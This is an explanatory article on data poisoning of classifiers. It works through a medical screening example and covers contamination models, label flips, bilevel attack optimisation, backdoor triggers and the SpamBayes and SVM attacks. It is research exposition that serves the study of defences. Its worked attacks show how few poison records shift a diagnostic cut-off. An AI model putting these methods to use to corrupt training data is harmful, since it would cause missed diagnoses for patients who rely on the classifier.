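# How poisoned training data changes the risk a classifier minimises, and what follows for medical classifiers

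## What a classifier is trained to minimise, and where an attacker enters

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples a machine-learning system learns from so that the system behaves badly. A classifier takes an input, such as a blood result, an X-ray or an email, and outputs one of a fixed set of labels. A training program finds the classifier's rule for assigning labels by searching a family of possible rules for one that fits a collection of labelled examples, so anyone who can change some of the examples can also change the rule. Researchers have studied data poisoning since the mid-2000s, first in spam filters and network security, and later in image recognition, language and medicine.

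### The best possible rule for a screening test

In an invented screening programme, a laboratory test gives each person a score x, and a classifier uses the score to predict "disease" (y = +1) or "no disease" (y = −1). One person in ten has the disease. Healthy people's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sick people's scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. These figures define the clean distribution P, which is the distribution of scores and correct labels on which the programme will use and judge the classifier.

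The 0-1 loss of a classifier h on one person is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 if they agree. Its average over P is the clean risk,

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y],

which is just the probability of a wrong answer for the next person through the door. Answering "no disease" to everybody has a clean risk of 10%. That is a respectable-looking figure for a useless test, and a first hint that average error is a poor guide in medicine.

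How low can the clean risk go? That depends on the posterior η(x), the probability that a person with score x has the disease. In this example Bayes' theorem gives odds of

η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = (1/9) · e^(2x − 2),

where the 1/9 comes from the 10% prevalence. A score of 1 means a 10% chance of disease, a score of 2 means 45%, and a score of 3 means 86%. So a person with the typical score of a sick patient is still more likely to be healthy, because healthy people are so much more common.

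Predicting "disease" at score x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting "no disease" is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes rule makes the smaller error at each score by predicting disease exactly when η(x) exceeds 1/2, so no other rule that uses only x has a lower clean risk. Here the cut-off is a score of about 2.1. Out of 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, the rule finds 46 of the sick, misses 54 and wrongly flags 16 healthy people, for a clean risk of 7.0%.

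Three other measures describe the same classifier:

- Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the classifier labels positive, here 46%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it labels negative, here 98%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random sick person scores higher than a random healthy one. Here it is 0.92, wherever the cut-off lies.

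A clinic might well reject the Bayes rule, which minimises errors rather than harm. If the clinic considers one missed case as bad as nine false alarms, it should call people positive whenever η(x) exceeds 10%, which lowers the cut-off to 1. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 84%, and the clean risk more than doubles, to 16%.

### What training actually minimises

The programme has no access to P, only to data on n past patients with known diagnoses. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the rule from some family that has the lowest average loss on those n examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this as a search in which the sample average acts as a proxy for the true average. The proxy is good when the sample is large and has not been tampered with. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a sample average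 is likely to stray from its expectation. It implies that a fixed classifier's error rate on 10,000 independently drawn patients is within two percentage points of its clean risk with probability above 99.9%.

In practice there is one more substitution. Counting errors makes for an awkward search, because a small shift of the cut-off changes nothing until it passes somebody's score, so the count seldom indicates which way to move. Training programs therefore minimise a convex stand-in, as Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, set out for linear classifiers. The classifier first computes a number f(x), for a single score f(x) = wx + b, and outputs its sign. The product y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right and large when it is right by a wide margin. Two common losses are functions of that product:

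logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

The training loss, L, is the average of such a loss over a stated distribution. Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, usually with an added penalty on large weights w.

In the screening example, the average logistic loss over P is lowest at f(x) = 2x − 4.2, which is the logarithm of the odds above. The sign of f changes at a score of 2.1, the Bayes cut-off, so minimising the logistic loss also minimises the clean risk. This depends on the log-odds forming a straight line. For other distributions, or with the hinge loss, the line with the lowest training loss can differ from the line with the lowest clean risk even when no example is poisoned.

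An attacker can also exploit the gap between the two kinds of loss. Suppose a sick patient gets f(x) = −10, a confident wrong answer. The 0-1 loss is 1, as for any other error. The hinge loss is 11 and the logistic loss is about 10, compared with 1 and about 0.7 for a patient at the cut-off, f(x) = 0. A few examples far on the wrong side of the fitted line can therefore move it much more than their number would suggest.

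### Poisoning and evasion

So far we have assumed that the training examples come from P. Diochnos calls this a typical assumption in machine learning, and usually a crucial one for proving that a method works. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that the assumption generally fails in security-sensitive settings, where someone has a motive to supply misleading data.

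Diochnos calls the average 0-1 loss "risk" only when the examples come from an honest source. When the source is faulty, the same calculation gives a "disagreement rate", which is how often the classifier disagrees with whatever the source supplies. Training on poisoned data reduces the average loss on a mixture of clean and poison examples, and it may succeed completely at this while the clean risk goes up. Collecting more data does not help if the poison arrives in the same proportion, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

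Suya and colleagues describe the attack as a game with three steps. First, a clean training set is drawn from P. The attacker, who may know that set and the learning method, then adds a limited number of examples from an admissible set, which contains the examples that the data format or the victim's filters allow. Finally, the victim minimises the training loss on the clean and added examples together. The usual measure of the attack's success is excess risk, which is the clean risk of the resulting classifier minus that of a classifier trained on the clean data alone.

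A small excess risk can accompany a large fall in sensitivity. Suppose poisoning moves the screening cut-off from 2.1 to 3. The clean risk rises from 7.0% to 8.5%, an excess of 1.5 percentage points, but sensitivity falls from 46% to 16%, so the programme misses 84 of every 100 sick people instead of 54. AUROC stays at 0.92 because the scores have not changed.

Many systems take in new training data from outside, which gives an attacker a way to add examples. Biggio and colleagues thought direct access to an existing database was unlikely, but they gave the example of malware detection, where developers collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that invite attack. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that classifiers that keep learning after release are also exposed, especially when humans label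 little or none of the new training data. A screening programme that refits its cut-off every month on records from many clinics would be similarly exposed.

Evasion is a different attack, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks at the training stage from those at the deployment stage, and evasion belongs to the second group. For example, an attacker could tamper with one person's blood sample so that the score drops below 2.1. This leaves the cut-off and everyone else's results unchanged, whereas poisoning moves the cut-off, so patients whose samples nobody touched get wrong answers.

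Ordinary labelling mistakes also corrupt training data, and much of the same mathematics applies to them and to poisoning. Diochnos distinguishes the two by how the examples are selected. Under noise, a random process determines which examples can be corrupted, whereas a poisoner chooses them, up to a budget fixed in advance. A given number of bad examples can therefore do more harm when a poisoner selects them.

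### What attackers aim for

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise error across ordinary test cases. In the screening programme, it could cause so many wrong answers that doctors stop using the test. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors on one chosen case or group, such as a particular patient or everyone over 80, while the classifier works normally for the rest.

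A backdoor is a learned rule that changes the prediction only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. A trigger fits more easily in a scan, where it could be a small patch in one corner, than in a single test score. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, since somebody has to add the trigger to the input when the model is in use.

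Attacks with these aims raise the clean risk by very different amounts. NIST observes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in routine performance figures. If a targeted attack makes the classifier misclassify every member of a group that forms 1% of the population, the errors in that group add at most one percentage point to the clean risk. A backdoor may add nothing measurable, because inputs with the trigger hardly ever occur in P.

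Older papers are easy to misread because the vocabulary has changed. NIST uses "availability" poisoning to mean indiscriminate poisoning. In the spam-filter work of the 2000s, an availability attack was one that caused false positives, an integrity attack was one that caused false negatives, and either could be targeted or indiscriminate. The older distinction is worth keeping for a screening test because false alarms and missed cases harm different people.

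### From spam filters to support vector machines

Spam filters were a natural first target because their owners retrained them on mail from strangers. A Bayesian filter scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguished attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to turn innocent words into "spammy" ones, so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. The second kind works through training. In a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter, and its precision fell. Both NIST and Cinà and colleagues date the first poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures of computer worms. The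 Dalhousie experiment seems to be a reasonable candidate for an earlier one.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured the effect on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attack emails contained large numbers of words that also occur in legitimate mail. With 101 such emails, about 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. The 1% figure somewhat understates the amount of poisoned data, because the attack emails were very long. In one version, attack emails making up 2% of the messages contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original dataset.

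All of these emails were correctly labelled as spam. Poisoning can work with correct labels as long as the examples are unrepresentative in a harmful way.

Nelson and colleagues also tested attacks that each aimed to block one particular legitimate email, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets. Cinà and colleagues date the first targeted poisoning to 2017, but this 2008 experiment fits their definition. The later date fits the attacks on image classifiers better.

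The spam attacks relied on knowing how one kind of filter scores words. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used optimisation instead. Their attacker looks for the single extra training example that most increases the retrained SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set. A small change to the example generally changes the SVM's solution smoothly, so the attacker can calculate which direction to move the example in to increase the loss fastest. The attacker starts with a copy of a real example with its label flipped, moves it a small step in that direction, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops growing.

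They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they displayed, one added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of the flipped label alone. But the attacker knew the full training set, an assumption they call generally unrealistic, and with so few images the error varied a lot from run to run. Suya and colleagues later faulted early evaluations for relying on heavily subsampled digit data. The lasting contribution was the formulation, in which one optimisation (the attacker's) contains another (the victim's training). Backdoors entered the literature in 2017, when Gu and colleagues showed with BadNets that adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels was enough to make an image classifier assign any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class.

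## Writing the poisoned training distribution as a formula

The spam filters, SVMs and image classifiers in these experiments all trained on a pool that held clean and poison examples together. Suppose that a share ε of the pool is poison. A random draw from the pool then comes from the poison distribution Q with probability ε and from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε, so the poisoned distribution is the mixture

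(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Statisticians call this Huber contamination, after Peter Huber, who used it in the 1960s to study estimates that stay reliable when some data are bad.

Averages over a mixture are easy to work out, because they are mixtures of the separate averages. Write L_P(f) for the average training loss of a classifier f over P, and L_Q(f) for its average over Q. Training on the pool minimises

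(1 − ε)L_P(f) + εL_Q(f).

Training therefore favours a classifier with higher loss on clean examples whenever its lower loss on poisoned examples more than offsets the increase. We still judge the classifier by the clean risk R(f), which does not include Q.

In the screening programme, suppose the pool has 9,800 clean records and 200 poison records, that every poison record has a score of 3 and the label "no disease", and that training picks the cut-off with the fewest errors. The Bayes cut-off of 2.1 gets about 687 clean records and all 200 poison records wrong, for about 887 errors. A rule that calls people positive only above 3 gets about 836 clean records wrong and none of the poison records. Training therefore picks the cut-off of 3, with the large loss of sensitivity described earlier. About 150 poison records would have been enough to cause this switch. The numbers would be different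 with the logistic or hinge loss.

### Poison share and relative budget

Some papers count poison as a fraction of the whole training set, which is the poison share ε. Others divide the number of poison examples by the number of clean ones, which gives the relative budget r. The two are related by

r = ε/(1 − ε) and ε = r/(1 + r).

The difference between the share and the relative budget hardly matters for small amounts of poison. The 200 poison records above are a share of 2% and a relative budget of 2.04%. Nelson and colleagues probably used 101 attack emails against 10,000 clean ones because 101 is 1% of the combined total. The difference matters a good deal when there is more poison. A relative budget of 25% is a share of 20%, and a relative budget of 100% means that half the training set is poison.

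Suya and colleagues limit the attacker by relative budget, and their victim minimises L_P(f) + r·L_Q(f). Dividing this by 1 + r gives the formula above without changing which classifier minimises it. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) also starts from the relative budget and makes the same conversion.

### Replacing, relabelling and nudging examples

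The mixture describes an attacker who can add examples but cannot touch the clean ones. Researchers also study attackers with other powers:

| Model | What the learner trains on | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (1 − ε)P + εQ | Insert examples from Q |
| Replacement | P − εA + εQ | Remove a chosen part A of the clean data and put Q in its place |
| Label flips | The inputs of P with some labels changed | Change up to a share ε of the labels, and no inputs |
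| Small input changes | Pairs (x + δ(x), y), with (x, y) from P | Move inputs a limited distance, and change no labels |
| Malicious noise | A sample in which chance opens each example to tampering with probability ε | Put anything in place of an opened example |
| Nasty noise | A sample of n examples, about εn of them corrupt | Look at the whole sample, then choose which examples to replace |

If the attacker replaces records at random, the removed part A matches P, and the replacement formula reduces to the mixture. Choosing which records to remove can have a much larger effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 screening records come from sick patients. Replacing 500 of those 1,000 records (5% of the data) with healthy ones halves the apparent prevalence from 10% to 5%. An attacker who could only add healthy records would need to add 10,000 to reach the same prevalence.

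An attacker can imitate removal more easily by adding, for each sick record, one with the same score and the opposite label. Any rule gets exactly one of the two wrong, so the pair has no effect on which rule makes the fewest errors. Cancelling 500 sick records and adding 500 healthy ones takes 1,000 additions, compared with 500 replacements. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for learning algorithms whose output does not change when someone adds such a contradictory pair. If an algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious noise at some rate, there is an efficient algorithm that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below half of that. The output of logistic regression does change, because the combined logistic loss on a contradictory pair is lowest at f(x) = 0, so each pair pulls the classifier towards uncertainty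 at that score.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that an attacker can make a bad outcome of training almost certain by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when every substitute has a correct label. The outcome could be a wrong answer for one particular patient, provided it already happens with a small but not negligible probability when the data are clean. The attacker would need to replace on the order of 100 records in 10,000, or 1,000 in a million, so the required share shrinks as the data set grows. The proof uses the geometric fact that, if the training sets that lead to the bad outcome are not too rare, almost every other randomly drawn training set is only about √m substitutions away from one of them.

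The theorem shows that a suitable set of substitutes exists, but it does not give a practical method for finding it. The attacker must also see the full training set first. The theorem applies only to outcomes that clean training already produces occasionally, so it does not imply that √m substitutions can ruin the classifier for everyone.

Label flips don't change the distribution of inputs. In the screening programme, the scores in the training data would look normal, and only the posterior η(x), the fraction of patients with score x who are labelled "disease", would change.

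An attacker can also keep every label and nudge the inputs. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe this with a function δ that assigns each input x a change δ(x), with a cap on how far any coordinate may move. Writing ℓ for the loss on a single example, training minimises the expected loss over the modified pairs,

E[ℓ(f(x + δ(x)), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

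Here the budget limits the size of the changes, and the attacker may change every example. If the attacker can change only a random share ε of the examples, the mixture formula applies again, with Q as the distribution of modified pairs.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats the same kind of attack as a choice among all distributions within a certain ∞-Wasserstein distance of P. Roughly, two distributions are within distance d if you can turn one into the other by moving each example by at most d without changing its label.

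They give an example in which tiny changes to the training data do great damage. Two classes are equally common. One strong feature averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and 10,000 weak features average +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier is right 92% of the time because it combines the many weak features with the strong one. The attacker then moves each weak feature by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation, towards the other class. The weak features now average −0.01 in the positive class and +0.01 in the negative class. The best classifier for the altered data learns this reversed pattern and is right only 50% of the time on clean data.

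All the distribution formulas assume that only the overall make-up of the training data matters. Tao and colleagues note that this is reasonable when the victim shuffles the examples before training. If the victim processes them in a fixed order, an attacker might also exploit the order, and no formula of this type would capture that.

### Noise and poisoning

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by whether chance or the attacker selects the examples. One of his examples shows how much this can matter. In a medical version of it, each patient has a list of findings, each present or absent, and the correct diagnosis depends only on how many are present. For each number of findings, a learner that minimises errors predicts the most common label among the training patients with that number. An attacker can reverse the prediction for a given number by flipping just over half of those patients'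 labels. If the chosen numbers cover 10% of patients, flipping slightly more than 5% of all labels makes the classifier wrong for all of them.

If chance flips 5% of the labels instead, then about 5% are wrong at every number of findings. With enough data the majority is right everywhere, and the learned classifier makes no errors at all. (The attack also needs a large sample, and enough different findings that no single number covers many patients.)

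The choice of which examples to change matters more here than any malice in how they are changed. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can choose whether to flip a label, but only when a coin toss allows it. If some rule in the family is always correct, a learner that minimises errors needs no more data against this adversary than against random flips at the same rate, because each flip the adversary declines to make either improves the correct rule's standing against the other rules or leaves it unchanged.

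Malicious noise gives the adversary more freedom, because it can replace an opened example with any input and label. If the adversary fixes a distribution Q in advance and draws every replacement from it, the training data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ exactly. If the adversary reacts to earlier examples, later ones depend on them and no single Q describes the sample. Diochnos classifies malicious noise as noise when examples arrive one by one, and as poisoning when the adversary can make a limited number of changes to a finished data set. He classifies nasty noise as poisoning despite its name. Blanc and colleagues, like most of the theoretical literature, call both noise.

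A nasty adversary has two advantages over a malicious one, since it sees the whole sample before acting and can remove examples of its choice. Seeing the sample first helps rather little. Blanc and colleagues build on a recent theorem by Blanc and Valiant that, in a broad sense, an adversary who knows the data is no harder to withstand than one who must commit to a poisoned distribution beforehand. This partly justifies writing the attack as a distribution. But the theorem concerns whether some algorithm can succeed, possibly a modified one with more data, so it gives no assurance to a hospital that fits the same logistic regression as before.

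The effect of removing examples depends on whether the algorithm's guarantee holds for every input distribution or the algorithm is designed for one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that removal adds essentially nothing in the first case, because deleting examples just produces another input distribution, which the guarantee already covers. In the second case, the tolerable rate of malicious noise can exceed the tolerable rate of nasty noise by any factor, assuming that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

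The classification problem behind the second result is artificial. The labels encode a secret key, which the learner has to recover. A malicious adversary can only contradict parts of the key, so the learner can detect which parts are in dispute, whereas a nasty adversary can overwrite them without leaving a contradiction. A similar difference seems likely in a patient database, where a duplicate record with a conflicting diagnosis is easier to notice than an edited record.

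### The attacker's two-level problem

With the mixture in hand, the best indiscriminate attack has a compact definition. The attacker looks for the Q that solves

maximise R(f_Q), where f_Q minimises (1 − ε)L_P(f) + εL_Q(f),

with Q limited to the admissible set. Problems with this nested form are called bilevel.

Papers define the admissible set differently. Suya and colleagues specify which individual examples the attacker may use, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues restrict the poison distribution as a whole, for instance to distributions close to P. The second approach can also represent a victim who checks whether a batch of new records looks normal on average.

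Other attack aims change only the outer part of the problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) writes both levels of a targeted attack as minimisations. The victim minimises the loss on the training set, and the attacker minimises a loss that measures the model's failure to give the wrong answer the attacker wants. For backdoors, Zhu and colleagues have the attacker minimise this kind of loss over inputs that carry the trigger.

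The problem is hard mainly because the attacker controls the classifier only through its training. To evaluate a candidate Q, the attacker has to work out which classifier it would produce, which in principle means training one for every candidate. The clean risk is also as awkward to maximise as to minimise, so Biggio and colleagues used the hinge loss instead. A step-by-step search like theirs can stop where no small step helps, even though a very different example would do more damage.

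There are more than 10^240 ways to choose 100 labels to flip out of 10,000, so trying them all is infeasible. Results on bilevel problems in general suggest that no fast method works every time. Even when both levels involve only linear functions and constraints, the problem is NP-hard, as Jeroslow first showed and *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) recounts. If the variables must be whole numbers, *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) places the problem one level above NP, in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Roughly speaking, even checking a proposed solution can then require solving an NP-hard problem. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, found that bilevel problems with polynomial functions are at least this hard.

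These are worst cases over broad families of problems, and poisoning a linear classifier is probably not among the hardest. The victim's training problem is convex and easy to solve, so a proposed set of label flips can be checked by retraining once. The label-flipping problem is therefore in NP, though finding the best flips may still be intractable.

The problem is harder for neural networks, because the attacker has no exact solution of the victim's training problem to work with. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that early attacks needed one. Later methods approximate it by tracing the effect of a poison example through some of the training steps. In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues still listed the amount of computation required as an open challenge, although they thought that solving the bilevel problem should produce stronger and stealthier attacks. Progress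 on exact formulations is slow even for simple models. A poisoning test in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses a regression with only 100 training points, where the attacker spreads a fixed total of changes over the recorded outcomes.

### When the formula applies to a real data set

A real attacker works with a particular data set of n records, while the formula describes distributions. Suya and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best attack on a large data set does almost exactly as much damage as the best attack on the distribution.

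1. With enough clean data, the average training loss in the sample is within some small amount a of its true value for every classifier in the family at once. This is called uniform convergence. The classifier that minimises the sample loss then has a true loss within 2a of the minimum.
2. The loss is strongly convex, which means that it rises at least as fast as (s/2)·d² at distance d from its minimum, for some s > 0. A classifier whose loss is within 2a of the minimum must therefore have parameters within 2√(a/s) of the best ones.
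3. The clean risk is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K times the distance between the parameters. The two clean risks therefore differ by at most 2K√(a/s).

Any finite set of poison examples is a distribution, so the best finite attack cannot do much better than the best distributional one. Conversely, an attacker can sample a finite set from the best Q and do nearly as well. Both results hold even if the attacker sees the clean records before choosing the poison, because uniform convergence covers every classifier that could result.

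For a linear classifier with a bounded hinge loss, a shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the bound on the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as much data. The actual gap may be far smaller than the bound.

The conditions are also slightly stricter than they look. The usual SVM penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex in w, but the condition strictly also requires a penalty on the intercept b, which Suya and colleagues leave out. The Lipschitz condition can fail when many patients have exactly the same inputs, as with a score made by counting symptoms. Even a small move of the cut-off past a common score then makes the clean risk jump.

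In a second theorem in the same paper, Suya and colleagues proved that the best attack can always use the full budget if every example that P can produce is admissible. This needed proof because a badly chosen extra example could undo some of the damage. Suppose the most damaging attack on 10,000 clean records needs only 100 poison records, but the attacker must use 300. The attacker can submit 198 ordinary records drawn from P and 102 harmful ones. The ratio of harmful to ordinary records is then 102 to 10,198, still 1%, so training leads to the same classifier.

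This can fail when the victim filters the data, because a filter that rejects some genuine records also stops the attacker from using them as padding. In such cases, the theorem can instead hold if the family of classifiers is convex and, for each classifier, there is some admissible mix of examples whose effects on the parameters cancel out. The attacker can then use the rest of the budget for that mix.

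Researchers can use the theorem to check their experiments. If an attack does less damage with a larger budget, and one of the conditions holds, then it was not the best possible attack. But an attack that does steadily more damage as its budget grows may still be mediocre.

For neural networks, the comparison between finite and distributional attacks fails at the second step because the training loss is not convex in the parameters and usually has many minima. Swapping two hidden units and their connections, for example, gives a network with different parameters but identical predictions. Two networks can also fit the training data equally well but disagree about new patients. We therefore can't infer how close two networks are from a small difference in loss, and f_Q may not be a unique classifier. An attacker would have to consider what training produces on average, or in the best or worst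 case, over different random starting points. Lu and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by requiring only that the average gradient of the loss over the mixture be zero. Every smooth minimum meets this condition, but other points can too.

The padding argument is stronger. Adding ordinary records in the right proportion leaves the poisoned distribution unchanged, so any training method that depends only on that distribution should produce the same range of networks.

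## How corrupted labels move the decision threshold

With plenty of data and a flexible family of rules, training approaches the Bayes rule for the distribution the examples come from. When the training set is poisoned, that rule depends on the poisoned posterior η̃(x), the probability that a training record with input x is labelled positive.

### The posterior under contamination

Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of inputs under P and Q, and η_Q(x) for the fraction of poison examples at x with a positive label. Near x, the training set contains clean examples in proportion to (1 − ε)p(x) and poison examples in proportion to εq(x). Dividing the positive labels by the total gives

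η̃(x) = [(1 − ε)p(x)η(x) + εq(x)η_Q(x)] / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)].

The posterior in the poisoned training data is a weighted average of the clean and poison posteriors, with weights that vary from one input to the next. A tiny share of poison can dominate this average at inputs where clean examples are scarce.

Suppose the Bayes rule for clean data predicts "no disease" at x, so η(x) is below 1/2. Rearranging η̃(x) > 1/2 shows that the prediction changes to "disease" when

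r·q(x)·(2η_Q(x) − 1) > p(x)·(1 − 2η(x)),

where r is the relative budget. The left side is the surplus of positive labels among the poison examples at x, and the right side is the surplus of negative labels among the clean ones. Reversing the signs gives the condition for a change in the other direction. The easiest predictions to change are those where the clean labels are almost evenly split.

Suppose an attacker adds records to the screening programme's training data that have scores like those of sick patients but are labelled "no disease". With a relative budget of 6%, the cut-off rises from 2.10 to 2.56. With 10%, these records match the number of real sick patients at every score, so the Bayes rule never predicts disease.

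The earlier attack with 200 identical records at a score of 3 moved the cut-off only because every rule in the family was a cut-off. A fully flexible learner would have changed its answer only at a score of exactly 3, which hardly any clean record has, so the attack would have harmed almost nobody. The formula for η̃(x) therefore describes flexible learners best. A rigid family of rules can spread the damage to inputs that the attacker did not tamper with.

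*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) shows how an attacker can use the formula to learn what fraction t of the training records has some property, such as a negative tone in a company's emails. The attacker adds typical records with that property and labels them all positive. Among inputs with the property, those with 1 − 2η(x) below r/t then change to positive, so the changed predictions reveal t. With a 10% poison share, an input with η(x) = 0.37 becomes positive if t is 30% but stays negative if t is 70%. On census records and the Enron emails, this kind of attack distinguished between two candidate fractions more than 90% of the time with about 10% poison. This is decent evidence that trained models shift roughly as the formula predicts, although the attacker also trained a second model to work out which predictions were informative.

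### Random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers

Now suppose that nobody adds any records, but each label flips with the same probability ρ, below 1/2, regardless of the input and the correct label. A classifier h disagrees with the resulting label in two cases:

- h is wrong and the label is intact, with probability (1 − ρ)R(h).
- h is right and the label has flipped, with probability ρ(1 − R(h)).

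Adding them gives

noisy risk = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(h).

Diochnos attributes this identity to Angluin and Laird, who introduced the random-flip model in 1988. Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk, even in a family where every classifier makes some errors. With 20% of labels flipped, the cut-off of 2.1 still has a lower risk than the cut-off of 3, but the gap shrinks from 1.5 percentage points (7.0% versus 8.5%) to 0.9 (24.2% versus 25.1%).

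Because the gap is smaller, the learner needs more data. To avoid every classifier whose clean risk exceeds the best by g, it has to estimate each noisy risk to within about (1 − 2ρ)g/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires a number of examples proportional to 1/[(1 − 2ρ)²g²]. Flipping 10% of labels therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1.6, flipping 20% by 2.8 and flipping 40% by 25.

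If some classifier in the family is always right, its noisy risk is exactly the flip rate ρ, so a learner can estimate ρ from the lowest rate at which any classifier in the family disagrees with the labels in a large sample. This doesn't work for the screening test, where even the best rule is wrong 7% of the time. A lowest disagreement rate of 24.2% could come from a 20% flip rate, or from a lower flip rate and a less informative test.

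The posterior shows the same robustness, because η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2). But flipping labels leaves only the cut-off of 1/2 unchanged. With 10% of labels flipped, η̃(x) is above 10% for every patient, so a clinic that acts on any probability above 10% would call every patient positive.

### Why the same flips can defeat a convex loss

The identity applies to the number of errors. Diochnos recounts a proof that minimising this number is NP-hard, even for rules of the form "positive if all of these findings are present". Training programs minimise convex losses instead, and the identity fails for most of them.

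Write z = y·f(x) and let φ(z) be the loss. With random flips, the expected loss on an example is

(1 − ρ)φ(z) + ρφ(−z) = (1 − 2ρ)φ(z) + ρ[φ(z) + φ(−z)].

For the 0-1 loss, the last bracket always equals 1 (leaving aside ties at z = 0), which gives the identity again. For the logistic loss, it rises from about 1.4 at z = 0 to about 10 at z = 10, so random flips act like a penalty on confident answers, including correct ones.

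Even in the screening programme, flipping 10% of labels at random changes the line that minimises the logistic loss from f(x) = 2x − 4.2 to about f(x) = 0.74x − 1.88. The cut-off moves from 2.10 to 2.53 and sensitivity drops from 46% to 30%, although the Bayes rule for the noisy data has not moved. The log-odds of the noisy posterior level off at about ±2.2, and a straight line cannot fit that shape, so more data would not bring the cut-off back.

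Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that this effect can be severe. They used four training examples with two features, all labelled positive, and classifiers of the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In one version, one example is at (1, 0), two are at (0.02, −0.02) and one is at (0.02, 0.1). Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 classifies all four correctly.

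With 10% random flips, the logistic loss is lowest at about f(x) = 2.5x₁ + 9.3x₂, which gets both copies of (0.02, −0.02) wrong:

1. The flipped copies of (1, 0) make a large w₁ expensive, so w₁ stays near 2.5.
2. If w₂ were zero, f would be only about 0.05 at the other three examples, where the logistic loss is well above its minimum.
3. Raising w₂ increases f at (0.02, 0.1) five times as fast as it decreases f at each of the two copies. The total loss falls, and it keeps falling until after the copies have crossed to the wrong side.

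Without flips, w₁ could simply grow until all four answers were confident and correct. (The classifiers have no intercept, which might look like a cheat, since an intercept would allow "always positive". But adding a mirror image of each example, with the signs of its features and its label reversed, produces the same failure with an intercept.)

Long and Servedio showed that for any flip rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, and any smooth convex loss that falls to zero for confident correct answers, some data set of this kind produces a 50% clean error. Their theorem covers the logistic loss but not the hinge loss, which has a corner. The hinge loss still fails on these four examples, where its minimum is at f(x) = x₁ + 9.8x₂. They also ran three boosting algorithms, which combine simple rules by weighted vote, on a related data set with 10% of labels flipped. The average training errors were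 between 27% and 33%.

Later papers disagreed about the cause of the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attributed it to the linear family. A decision tree can put each distinct input in its own leaf, where most labels are positive, and so predict correctly. They proved that a boosting algorithm with a convex loss learns the Bayes rule on the same data, at any flip rate below 1/2, if it builds trees or several other kinds of model. Their analysis assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it does not settle whether a tree would overfit the flipped labels. Long and Servedio had already explained that their result depends on restricting f to linear functions, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

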